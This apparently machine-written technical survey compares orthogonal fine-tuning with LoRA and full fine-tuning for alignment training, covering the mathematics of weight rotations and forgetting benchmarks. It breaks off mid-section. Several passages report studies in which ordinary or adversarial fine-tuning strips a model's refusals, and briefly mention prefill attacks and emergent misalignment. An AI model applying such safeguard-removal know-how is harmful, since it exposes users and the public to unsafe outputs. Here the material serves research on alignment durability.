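# Orthogonal fine-tuning and alignment: whether preserving weight geometry keeps knowledge while dispositions change

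## Fine-tuning, knowledge and dispositions

Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) adapts a trained neural network by rotating its weights instead of changing them freely. *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for image generators, and researchers have since applied it to language models. Training a language model to behave differently often damages its knowledge. Rotation preserves part of the structure of the original weights, and the hope is that the knowledge is stored in that part. OFT is therefore an obvious method to try for alignment training, which aims to make a model act as people intend without changing what it knows.

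### Weights and training

A language model takes in a text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Most of its adjustable numbers, the weights, sit in rectangular tables called weight matrices. OpenAI's GPT-3 is a stack of blocks with six of these matrices each, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026). Each matrix turns one list of numbers into another. In the literature on orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT), a neuron is one weight vector of such a matrix. The network multiplies it with the input, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get one number of the output. That number depends on the neuron's length and on the angle between the neuron and the input. Qiu and colleagues write neurons as columns of the matrix, while other papers write them as rows, which matters when comparing their formulas.

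In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a large body of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. Most of what a model knows comes from this stage. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model in the same way on a much smaller set of example answers. For safety training, the examples might be harmful requests paired with refusals.

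Preference training uses pairs of answers, one better and one worse. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as fitting a separate reward model to such pairs and then optimizing the language model against it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning is a wider category in which the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from a program that checks sums, for example, rather than from people.

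### Four ways of limiting change

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, with no limit on the form of the change. Developers usually use a small learning rate, which keeps each training step small. Qiu and colleagues point out that this implicitly favors new weights that are close to the old ones. However, enough small steps can still add up to a large change.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained matrix and adds to it the product of two thin trainable matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but at rank 32 LoRA trains only 262,144 numbers. LoRA limits the rank of the change, which is the number of independent directions in which the new matrix can differ from the old one. It does not limit how large the change can be along those directions.

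OFT also freezes the pretrained matrix, but multiplies it by a trainable orthogonal matrix that rotates all the neurons in a layer together. This preserves each neuron's length and the angle between each pair of neurons. OFT doesn't limit the rank of the weight change or the distance from the pretrained weights, although Qiu and colleagues offer a variant that caps how far the neurons may rotate. A low-rank LoRA update can therefore change the neurons' lengths and angles substantially, and a rotation that preserves them can have high rank.

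A KL penalty constrains a model's outputs rather than its weights. It adds a term to the training objective that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the same model before this round of training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a soft constraint, meaning that a large enough gain elsewhere in the objective can outweigh the penalty. Developers can combine it with any of the other three methods.

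Sun and colleagues' method also has "orthogonal" in its name, but it uses subspace projection, a different operation from OFT. It removes from each safety update the part that points along the gradients of a few general skills, and it does not rotate the weights.

### Telling knowledge from disposition

A disposition is a stable tendency in how a model acts, such as refusing harmful requests or preferring concise answers. Knowledge here means the facts and skills the model can use. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck et al., 2026) bases its test suite on much the same distinction, between what a model can do under ideal prompting and what it will do by default.

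In practice, researchers distinguish knowledge from dispositions by how they measure them. They measure knowledge by accuracy on question-answering and reasoning benchmarks such as MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects), SimpleQA (short factual questions with open answers) or GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems). For dispositions, they count refusals, have judges grade open-ended answers for misalignment, or calculate a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Misalignment grades matter for studying emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow training on a narrow set of harmful examples. Betley and colleagues reported this effect, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) discusses it alongside older ways of breaking a model's safeguards.

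Fine-tuning can change disposition scores much more than knowledge scores. When Thede and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on a mixture of legal and general examples, knowledge scores fell by 4.3% relative to the starting models, while verbosity fell by 35.8%. For Gemma models, the figures were 11.3% and 39.3%.

A knowledge test is also a test of behavior, because the model has to answer. If a model says "I don't know" after alignment training to a question it used to get right, its accuracy score is the same whether it has lost the fact or picked up a habit of saying it doesn't know.

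In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small Qwen model on GSM8K with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability a, the average reward for answering is a − λ(1 − a), so answering beats abstaining only when a exceeds λ/(1 + λ). Before training, the model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so the break-even penalty was 2.34. At four times that penalty, answering beats abstaining only above about 90% accuracy. After 100 steps, the models from both training runs abstained on at least 99% of 500 held-out problems, including every problem the original model had solved in all eight tries.

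The model had almost certainly not forgotten its arithmetic. The reward had made abstaining a better choice than answering. While the model still answered some of the training problems, its accuracy on those rose to 80% in one run and 77% in the other. Skipping hard problems could explain part of that rise, but accuracy rose in much the same way in runs with a low penalty, where the model hardly abstained at all.

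Results are more mixed in other cases. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two models that their developers had fine-tuned to abstain when retrieved documents do not contain the answer. The smaller model declined 395 answerable questions, 43% of which its starting model had answered correctly. The larger model declined 401, and its starting model had answered 52% of them correctly. So the starting models could answer about half of the declined questions. On the rest, declining may be an improvement.

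One check is to sort the questions beforehand by whether the starting model answered them correctly, as *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) does, and examine the known ones separately. This shows where the loss occurs but not why. Another check is to remove the option to abstain. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models that had chosen "Unknown" got about 66% right once that option was gone, while guessing would get 50%.

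A more thorough way to check whether knowledge survives fine-tuning is to measure how fast a lost ability returns with retraining. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained a small model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before step 100, but its internal representations of French sentences lasted until about step 100. While they lasted, renewed training on French restored the language at once. Later, relearning was much harder. The model did lose knowledge, but only after its behavior had changed. In larger code-writing models, they found the same separation only in limited cases. Still, the result supports the caution in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) that accuracy at a single point in training cannot distinguish erased knowledge from hidden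 knowledge.

### Forgetting and the alignment tax

The literature mostly measures forgetting as the drop in a model's score on abilities that it had before fine-tuning and that the fine-tuning did not target. The alignment tax is the same drop when alignment training causes it. Sun and colleagues define it as the score on a set of general tests before alignment minus the score after. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of it to Askell and colleagues in 2021. Some writers define the alignment tax more broadly, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts the difficulty of implementing a safety technique. The narrower definition, lost score, is the relevant one for OFT.

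*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that researchers should measure the tax jointly with safety and not assume it is unavoidable. The results of Sun and colleagues support this, because the effect of fine-tuning varied across benchmarks in ways that a single figure would mostly hide. After supervised fine-tuning on refusals, Llama 3.1 8B lost ten points on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and one point on MMLU, but gained nearly two points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

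The definition also has the same weakness as the "I don't know" case, because it counts a habit of not answering as lost capability. In the same results, when Sun and colleagues trained Llama with LoRA, first on refusals and then with DPO, it scored almost perfectly on resisting harmful requests, but its GPQA score fell from 22.9% to 10.3%. Blind guessing earns 25% on GPQA's four-option questions, so ignorance alone does not explain a score that low. The most likely explanation is that the model often gave no usable answer, because it either refused or got the format wrong, so the score exaggerates how much it had forgotten.

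### What "sturdy" can mean

People who call a model's alignment robust may mean that it withstands difficult inputs, changes to the model made with harmless intent, or changes made with hostile intent. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) separates failures caused by inputs from failures caused by changes to the model. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark of 21 open-weight models, covers both harmless and hostile fine-tuning.

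Robustness to adversarial prompts concerns attacks that leave the model's weights fixed, such as disguising a harmful request or writing the opening words of a compliant answer and letting the model continue.

Safety training can lose most of its effect when a later user fine-tunes the model for a harmless purpose. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training until none of the harmful requests in their test set succeeded. After full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instruction examples, 85.7% of the requests succeeded. MMLU also fell from 66.5% to 52.5%, so knowledge was damaged too. Qwen 2.5 7B showed a clearer contrast between refusals and knowledge, with 72.4% of requests succeeding and MMLU falling by only three points. Training on ten safety examples returned the success rate to zero in both model families, which suggests that the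 ordinary fine-tuning had disrupted the refusals without erasing what they depend on.

Durability also depends on the method of later training. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), harmless fine-tuning with LoRA wiped out newly added safety training, raising one model's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama 3 8B Instruct ended at only 0.12. But the developer's own safety training can be much less durable under full fine-tuning. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the closely related Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on their 100 examples, 2.4% of harmful requests succeeded after LoRA and 75.4% after full fine-tuning.

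Durability against deliberate reversal is a harder standard, because the attacker picks the data and the method and can keep going until something works. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reviews earlier experiments that removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 adversarial examples and other models' safeguards with 100. It is more useful to measure how many examples or how much computing time the reversal takes than whether it succeeds at all.

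A model can have one of these properties and lack another. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested a safety-training method called Deep Alignment on Google's Gemma 2, with prompts in which the attacker had already written a long stretch of the harmful answer. Fine-tuning the model on harmless data quickly undid its refusals.

### The two questions

Preserving the geometry of a model's weights might allow training to change its dispositions while keeping its knowledge. In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem as a trade-off between adapting to a new task and resisting forgetting. Both need to be measured, because a method that hardly changes the model will cause very little forgetting but also very little adaptation.

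Is alignment trained with orthogonal fine-tuning more robust, or easier to reverse, than alignment trained with LoRA, full fine-tuning or a KL penalty? This question needs separate answers for adversarial prompts, harmless later training and deliberate attempts at reversal.

Even if orthogonal fine-tuning preserves a model's knowledge, the disposition it installs may not last, because the constraint applies only to that training run and whoever trains the model next can use any method. The preserved knowledge also includes whatever the model knew about doing harm, which becomes available again once the refusals are gone. In the Qwen models that Guo and colleagues studied, refusals collapsed while most of the measured knowledge remained, so protecting knowledge does not necessarily protect refusals.

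Preserving a model's knowledge may conflict with making its alignment last. If an aligned model keeps most of the structure of its unaligned original, further training might easily restore the old dispositions. Restoring them might instead be hard, because a rotation can change a matrix in every direction at once, and a small later update may not easily undo that. The geometry alone doesn't determine which is true, so testing this requires experiments that train the same disposition under different constraints and then try to remove it.

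## What a rotation of the weights preserves and what it does not

OFT's mathematics comes from image-recognition research that had a different aim, to spread a layer's neurons as far apart as possible.

### From spreading neurons apart to keeping their angles

Large networks tend to contain neurons that point in nearly the same direction and so do nearly the same job. To discourage this, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Learning towards Minimum Hyperspherical Energy*, borrowed the Thomson problem from physics, which asks how electrons that repel each other settle on the surface of a sphere. They divided each neuron by its length, which places it on a sphere of radius 1 (a hypersphere, when there are more than three dimensions), and treated the neurons as the electrons. If ŵᵢ is neuron i after this scaling, the hyperspherical energy of a layer, in the form that OFT later used, is

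HE(W) = Σ 1/‖ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ‖, summed over all pairs with i ≠ j.

Neurons that are close together add large terms to the energy, so high energy means redundancy. Liu and colleagues added the energy to the training objective as a penalty and reported better results on several vision tasks.

Minimizing the energy directly proved hard. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Neural Networks via Minimizing Hyperspherical Energy*, attributed the difficulty to the number of dimensions and instead minimized the energy of lower-dimensional projections of the neurons. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Orthogonal Over-Parameterized Training*, avoided the minimization. If the entries of the neurons come from a normal distribution centered on zero, the neurons point in uniformly random directions, and their expected energy is already close to the minimum. Liu and colleagues froze these random neurons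 and trained one orthogonal matrix per layer to rotate them together. A shared rotation does not change the distances between neurons, so the energy stayed low throughout training. The networks still learned to classify images well, so rotating random neurons gives training considerable freedom.

Qiu and colleagues applied the same construction to a pretrained model, but used it to keep the energy at its pretrained value. They warned that minimizing the energy would probably destroy what the model had learned. They hypothesized that the angles between neurons are crucial for representing a network's knowledge.

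The orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) paper gives only indirect evidence that the angles among neurons hold a model's knowledge. A small autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input, was trained on pictures of flowers. At test time, each neuron's output was replaced with either the cosine of the angle between the neuron and its input or the magnitude alone. The cosines reconstructed the pictures almost perfectly, while the magnitudes produced nothing useful. However, a rotation changes these angles between neurons and inputs, whereas OFT preserves the angles between neurons. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rotating neurons is an effective way to change a model's output, but weaker evidence that the angles among them hold its knowledge.

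### What the algebra guarantees

From here on, W is the d × n weight matrix of a layer with d inputs and n neurons, and each column is one neuron. The layer's output for an input x is z = Wᵀx, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. An orthogonal matrix R is a square matrix with RᵀR = RRᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix. It represents a rotation or a reflection. OFT replaces the pretrained matrix W₀ with W = RW₀.

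The Gram matrix WᵀW lists the inner products of all pairs of neurons. Under OFT it cannot change:

WᵀW = (RW₀)ᵀ(RW₀) = W₀ᵀRᵀRW₀
= W₀ᵀW₀.

The other preserved quantities follow from the Gram matrix. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the neurons. Dividing each other entry by the lengths of its two neurons gives the cosine of the angle between them. The distance in the energy formula satisfies ‖ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ‖² = 2 − 2cos θᵢⱼ, so the energy depends only on the angles θᵢⱼ. The singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its principal directions. They are the square roots of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues, leaving out surplus zeros.

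Keeping the Gram matrix is a much stronger condition than keeping the energy, because the energy is a single number that many different arrangements of neurons share. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 382 fine-tuning methods by properties such as which weights they can reach, and cites the classical result that two matrices have the same Gram matrix exactly when an orthogonal matrix turns one into the other. For an invertible 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the Gram matrix has 8,390,656 independent entries and a rotation has 8,386,560 free parameters. These add up to the 16,777,216 entries of the weight matrix, so even with no further restrictions, OFT keeps slightly more than half of the layer's degrees of freedom fixed.

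Multiplying W₀ by an orthogonal matrix P on the right (W₀P), rather than on the left, makes each new neuron a mixture of the old ones. This keeps the singular values but not the neurons' lengths or the angles between them. For example, if P is a 45-degree rotation, the perpendicular neurons (3,0) and (0,1) become about (2.12, 0.71) and (−2.12, 0.71), which have equal lengths and are 143 degrees apart. The singular values are still 3 and 1, but the hyperspherical energy falls from 1.41 to 1.05.

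Papers that write neurons as rows write OFT as W₀R, which is the same operation as RW₀ here. But some software performs a different operation. Li and colleagues found that the OFT code in Hugging Face's PEFT, a widely used fine-tuning library, rotated the other side of the weight matrix up to version 0.13, as another package, LyCORIS, does by default. An experiment that used either of these implementations preserved the singular values, but not the angles between neurons that the theory of OFT is about.

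### The same geometry with different outputs

A layer's output depends on the angle between each neuron and the input, which a rotation of the neurons does not preserve. For example, rotating the same two neurons, (3,0) and (0,1), while the input stays at (1,0) changes the layer's output.

| Rotation | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 0) |
| 10 degrees | (2.95, 0.52) | (−0.17, 0.98) | (2.95, −0.17) |
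| 90 degrees | (0, 3) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |

The neurons have lengths 3 and 1 and are perpendicular in every row. A 10-degree rotation changes the output only slightly. After a 90-degree rotation, the neuron that responded strongly to this input outputs 0, and the other neuron's output goes from 0 to −1.

Rotating a layer's neurons by R has the same effect as leaving the layer alone and rotating its input the other way, since z = (RW₀)ᵀx = W₀ᵀ(Rᵀx). If the input is scrambled, the output will be too, even though the layer's own geometry is intact. A large random rotation of every layer would almost certainly make a language model produce noise, while the norms, angles, singular values and energy of its weights stayed unchanged.

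Orthogonality alone therefore does not preserve what a layer computes. Keeping the rotation small helps, because the output can move by at most σ‖R − I‖‖x‖, where σ is the largest singular value and ‖R − I‖ measures how far R is from the identity. For the 10-degree rotation, ‖R − I‖ is 0.17 and the limit is 0.52, while the output moved by 0.18. The constrained variant of OFT (COFT) from Qiu and colleagues keeps ‖R − I‖ below a chosen ε, a cap that ordinary OFT lacks. With a small ε, their image generator stayed close to the pretrained one, and with a larger ε it behaved like ordinary OFT. A larger rotation can also be harmless if it leaves unchanged the directions in which the layer's usual inputs lie.

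A matching change elsewhere in the network could also preserve the function. If the previous layer output Rx instead of x, the two rotations would cancel, because RᵀRx = x. OFT does not enforce this, and layers trained with it generally cannot achieve it exactly, because rotating a layer's outputs requires multiplying its matrix on the right, which mixes its neurons, and OFT multiplies only on the left. The nonlinear functions between many layers also make exact cancellation harder.

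### How to train a rotation

Gradient descent adjusts numbers independently, and an orthogonal matrix usually stops being orthogonal when its entries change independently. OFT gets around this by training a different matrix, Q, and computing R from it with the Cayley transform:

R = (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹.

Q must be skew-symmetric (Qᵀ = −Q), so its diagonal is zero and each entry below the diagonal is the negative of its mirror image above. The entries above the diagonal can take any value, and they are the trainable parameters. The transpose of R is (I + Q)⁻¹(I − Q). Its factors commute with those of R, so RᵀR = I for every such Q. Training starts at Q = 0, which gives R = I and leaves the pretrained model unchanged.

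In two dimensions, Q has one free entry q, and R is a rotation by 2 arctan q. Setting q to about 0.087 gives the 10-degree rotation in the table and setting it to 1 gives the 90-degree one, but no finite value gives 180 degrees. In higher dimensions as well, the Cayley transform cannot produce a matrix that exactly reverses any direction, so it cannot produce reflections. Qiu and colleagues found that excluding reflections made no difference in practice.

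A full rotation of 4,096 dimensions needs about 8.4 million parameters, too many for a method meant to train few. OFT therefore usually makes R block-diagonal, splitting the 4,096 input coordinates into groups and rotating each group separately. With a block size of 32, there are 128 blocks of 32 × 31/2 = 496 parameters each, or 63,488 in total. LoRA at rank 8 needs nearly the same number for the same matrix, 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, but only LoRA limits the rank of the change.

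OFT and LoRA settings are easy to compare incorrectly because r means different things in each. In Hugging Face's *OFT* documentation, r is the number of blocks, so a larger r means fewer trainable parameters, while in LoRA r is the rank, so a larger r means more.

The blocks restrict training further. As Li and colleagues point out, each block keeps its own partial Gram matrix, so the method freezes 128 smaller sets of inner products as well as their sum. *Parameter Efficient Quasi-Orthogonal Fine-Tuning via Givens Rotation* (2024) says the block form sacrifices expressiveness. It instead uses Givens rotations, each of which turns two coordinates by one angle, and a sequence of them can mix all the coordinates. Another variant, BOFT, chains sparse matrices in a "butterfly" pattern for the same reason. Such chains require the computer to store many intermediate results. In *Efficient Orthogonal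 Fine-Tuning with Principal Subspace Adaptation*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025) cite a training time nearly six times LoRA's for the relaxed version of the Givens method.

Wu and colleagues' method, PSOFT, rotates only within the directions that have the largest singular values and leaves the rest of the weight matrix unchanged. The two parts are perpendicular, so the rotation preserves the Gram matrix of the whole layer. PSOFT then adds trainable scaling factors that allow some change to the Gram matrix, because Wu and colleagues expect strict orthogonality to hinder adaptation.

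Householder reflections link orthogonal fine-tuning to LoRA. A Householder reflection, H = I − 2uuᵀ/‖u‖², mirrors space across the plane perpendicular to a trainable vector u. It differs from the identity by a rank-one matrix, so a product of r reflections changes the weights by a matrix of rank at most r. Li and colleagues prove that, when r is even and under mild conditions on the size and rank of the matrix, Householder reflection adaptation (HRA) can produce exactly those rank-r LoRA updates that are also rotations. Because its updates satisfy both constraints, HRA would be a useful comparison for testing whether low rank or orthogonality is responsible for a result.

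### Approximate rotations

OFTv2, from *Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is the version of OFT most relevant to large language models. The original method multiplied R into the weight matrix at every training step. OFTv2 rotates the input and then applies the frozen layer, computing W₀ᵀ(Rᵀx), which gives the same result with far less computation. Qiu and colleagues report training up to ten times faster with a third of the memory.

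They also replaced the matrix inverse in the Cayley transform with the first few terms of a series, (I − Q)⁻¹ = I + Q + Q² + …, which converges when ‖Q‖ is below 1. This condition usually holds because Q starts at zero and changes little during fine-tuning. Cutting the series short makes R only approximately orthogonal, so the proof above no longer holds exactly.

In the checkpoints measured so far, the departure from exact orthogonality is small. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Exact Orthogonality*, measured ‖RᵀR − I‖, which is zero for an exactly orthogonal matrix, in 5,184 blocks that OFTv2 had trained on language-understanding tasks. At the default setting it ranged from 0.00000013 to 0.014, where a value of 0.01 corresponds to stretching some direction by about half a percent. Using more terms of the series did not always reduce the error, which was larger at the default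 setting than with a shorter version on all three tasks they compared. Their own method uses the even simpler update I + S, with S skew-symmetric, and restores exact orthogonality whenever the norm of S reaches a set limit.

Small errors can add up when developers repeatedly merge a round of training into the weights and start another. In a simulation with small blocks and a new random Q each time, Li and colleagues found that the approximate map shrank the Gram matrix by about 0.2% after one merge, 6% after 50 and 22% after 200. Users may be running the approximation without knowing it. Hugging Face's documentation gives the exact transform as the default, but according to Li and colleagues the code has defaulted to the approximation since version 0.18.

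Qiu and colleagues conclude from OFTv2's good task performance that exact orthogonality is not strictly necessary. That is reasonable for learning new tasks, but experiments on forgetting are needed to test whether approximate orthogonality also protects old knowledge.

### Rotating both sides and rescaling neurons

Some methods rotate the matrix on both sides, to RW₀P. In *Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation*, Qiu, Buchholz and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method, POET, for training language models from scratch. They considered preserving the hyperspherical energy too restrictive for pretraining, so they chose to preserve only the singular values.

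*HOFT* (Moreno Arcas, Sanchis and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes with a two-sided rotation built from Householder reflections. It argues that two orthogonal matrices are necessary to reach every matrix with the same hyperspherical energy as the original. This argument wrongly assumes that matrices with equal singular values have equal energy. The 45-degree example above kept the singular values but changed the energy. HOFT is more flexible than OFT because it does not have to preserve the angles between neurons.

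Other variants add trainable magnitudes. Qiu and colleagues describe a re-scaled OFT with one positive scaling factor per neuron, which keeps the angles and the energy but changes the lengths and, in general, the singular values. In the convention used here, this is RW₀D, where D is a diagonal matrix of the factors. Their printed formula puts D on the left, which would instead rescale the input coordinates and change the angles. The difference matters in practice, since Li and colleagues found that the official code for the Givens method scales the inputs by default and so does not preserve the lengths, angles or singular values.

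| Update | Neuron lengths | Neuron angles | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| RW₀ (OFT) | kept | kept | kept |
| OFTv2 with the shortened series | nearly kept | nearly kept | nearly kept |
| RW₀P (POET, HOFT) | can change | can change | kept |
| RW₀D (re-scaled OFT) | can change | kept | can change |
| W₀ + AB (LoRA) | can change | can change | can change |

A result for a method called "orthogonal" is therefore evidence about the angles between neurons only if the implementation preserves those angles.

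### What exact rotations can never do

Li and colleagues show that if every matrix a method can reach has the form RW₀, with R exactly orthogonal, then no amount of training changes the Gram matrix, whatever the data or the objective. Merging the rotation into the weights and starting again does not change it either, because a product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal. Restarts do help LoRA, because merging K rounds of rank-r training can produce a change of rank up to K × r.

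An exact rotation cannot strengthen, weaken or switch off a neuron, and it cannot make two neurons more alike. It also cannot increase the layer's maximum amplification of an input. If the pretrained matrix is invertible, it cannot make the layer discard any direction of its input completely.

A rotation can reassign the amplification that the layer already has. The layer with neurons (3,0) and (0,1) stretches the input (1,0) by a factor of 3 and leaves the length of (0,1) unchanged. If a new task needs a threefold response to (0,1), a rotation can provide it only by turning the neurons 90 degrees, which cuts the response to (1,0) to a third and moves it to the other neuron. A rank-one LoRA update could lengthen the second neuron to (0,3), which breaks the geometry but leaves the output for (1,0) unchanged, so in this case it damages the old function less than the rotation does.

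The result applies to single matrices and assumes exact arithmetic. It limits what a whole network can compute less strictly, because the nonlinear steps between layers can turn a change of direction into a change of strength. Li and colleagues also state that the result does not show that keeping the Gram matrix makes a model retain knowledge.

### Whether changing a disposition could require more

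Exact OFT could not make a model refuse harmful requests if refusal required stronger neurons or larger singular values. One way to investigate whether refusal requires these changes is to look at how unconstrained post-training changes the weights.

Fine-tuning seems to leave the singular values of the weights mostly unchanged. *GRRR* (2026) found that they barely changed even where the total change to the weights was large. But one of its two measures is most sensitive to the largest singular values, and the other divides each change by the largest singular value, so a small singular value could double without much effect on either. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) plotted the singular values of attention matrices before and after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the curves were nearly indistinguishable.

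*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports a more direct test of whether the small changes in singular values matter. Restoring the original singular values in the fine-tuned matrices hardly changed performance, either on tasks like the training data or on different ones. This held for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-training multiplies the main singular values by nearly the same factor. An exact rotation leaves singular values unchanged, so it cannot produce this scaling, but adding a single trainable scale would be enough.

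These findings suggest that OFT loses little by preserving the singular values, but they don't show the same for preserving the angles between neurons. Any matrix factors as W₀ = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and the columns of U and V are the singular vectors, the principal directions on the input and output sides. OFT gives (RU)ΣVᵀ, which rotates U and leaves V fixed. According to *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, ordinary post-training changes both sets of vectors in nearly the same way. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* found that the leading singular vectors rotated by 25 to 30 degrees. The angles approached 90 degrees for the smallest singular values, but these values are often so close together that a tiny change in the weights can rotate their vectors a long way. Rotating V generally changes the Gram matrix. Ordinary post-training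 therefore looks more like a two-sided rotation, which POET and HOFT can represent but OFT cannot.

This doesn't mean that a new disposition needs a two-sided rotation, because unconstrained training makes whatever weight changes lower its objective fastest, and very different weights can produce the same behavior. Rotations can change a model's outputs drastically, so exact OFT can probably install most dispositions that developers want. The more likely problem is that, with neuron strengths fixed, it may have to rotate a layer's weights further than a less constrained method would, and so disturb responses unrelated to the disposition.

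## Benchmarks of forgetting under rotation, low-rank and full fine-tuning

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier comparison of forgetting under LoRA and full fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues cite it for the observation that LoRA retains pretrained knowledge better. Judging by the paper's title, this may be partly because LoRA learns less.

PEFT-Arena, which Huang and colleagues released in May 2026, measures learning and forgetting together and includes OFT. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which covers methods such as LoRA and OFT that train a small number of parameters and freeze the rest.

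### How PEFT-Arena measures gain and loss

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two models: Qwen2.5-7B, which had only been pretrained, and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. They trained each model on either 50,000 mathematics examples or 23,000 medical examples. The gain is the rise in average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems or eleven medical benchmarks. The loss is the fall in average score on three general tests: IFEval, Natural Questions (factual questions with short answers) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

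Training more parameters can usually teach a model more but also damage it more, so the comparison pairs OFT and LoRA settings of similar size. On Qwen, OFT with a block size of 32 trains 17.55 million parameters and LoRA at rank 8 trains 20.19 million. Larger OFT blocks and higher LoRA ranks both allow less restricted changes to the weights. Every supervised run made four passes through the data. The learning rate was 0.00005 for full fine-tuning and 0.0002 for all the parameter-efficient methods. Huang and colleagues ran each setting once.

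### Results on Qwen

Before training, Qwen scored 35.30% on mathematics, 46.36% on medicine and 46.97% on the general tests. The table gives the changes in percentage points after supervised fine-tuning.

| Method | Trainable parameters | Mathematics: gain | Mathematics: general change | Medicine: gain | Medicine: general change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7.61 billion | +15.33 | −12.74 | +7.27 | −12.56 |
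| OFT, block 16 | 8.49 million | +7.03 | −4.39 | −0.19 | −1.88 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 10.09 million | +7.03 | −5.31 | +0.76 | −10.55 |
| OFT, block 32 | 17.55 million | +11.63 | −2.60 | +2.27 | −4.57 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 20.19 million | +7.17 | −7.75 | +1.55 | −10.91 |
| OFT, block 64 | 35.68 million | +10.93 | −11.00 | +3.11 | −7.86 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40.37 million | +9.57 | −12.06 | +1.51 | −12.11 |
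| OFT, block 128 | 71.92 million | +12.47 | −9.99 | +6.04 | −10.08 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 80.74 million | +10.07 | −8.76 | +3.12 | −11.47 |

On mathematics, OFT at block size 32 achieved about three quarters of full fine-tuning's gain with a fifth of the forgetting. LoRA at rank 8 achieved less than half of full fine-tuning's gain, with three times as much forgetting as OFT. The contrast with MiSS, a LoRA variant, is even sharper. At its larger setting, MiSS gained exactly as much as OFT, 11.63 points, but lost 14.20 points to forgetting.

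OFT's advantage depends on block size. At block size 64 it lost 11.00 points on the general tests, more than four times as much as at block size 32, for a slightly smaller gain in mathematics. LoRA at rank 32 lost 8.76 points, less than either of the two larger OFT settings. Someone who tested only OFT at block size 64 and LoRA at rank 32 would have found similar gains and concluded that LoRA forgets less.

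In the medical results, OFT lost less than LoRA at all four block sizes, and both its gain and its loss grew steadily with block size. These results are better evidence for OFT than the headline figure because they don't depend on one favorable setting. They also show that OFT's advantage shrinks as it learns more. At block size 128, where its gain came closest to that of full fine-tuning, it lost 10.08 points, compared with 12.56 for full fine-tuning.

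Some methods preserved general scores because they learned the new task poorly or very little. VeRA, which trains only small scaling vectors around fixed random matrices, left Qwen's general scores almost unchanged but lowered its medical accuracy by 17.85 points. KeepLoRA, which keeps LoRA's updates away from the principal directions of the pretrained weights, lost 3.22 points on general scores after mathematics training but gained only 5.23 in mathematics.

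### Lost facts or unusable answers

Most of the jump in forgetting between block sizes 32 and 64 comes from one test. Qwen scored 26.40% on Natural Questions before training, 24.74% after mathematics training with OFT at block size 32, and 2.80% at block size 64. The difference between the last two scores accounts for about 7.3 of the 8.4 points between the two general averages.

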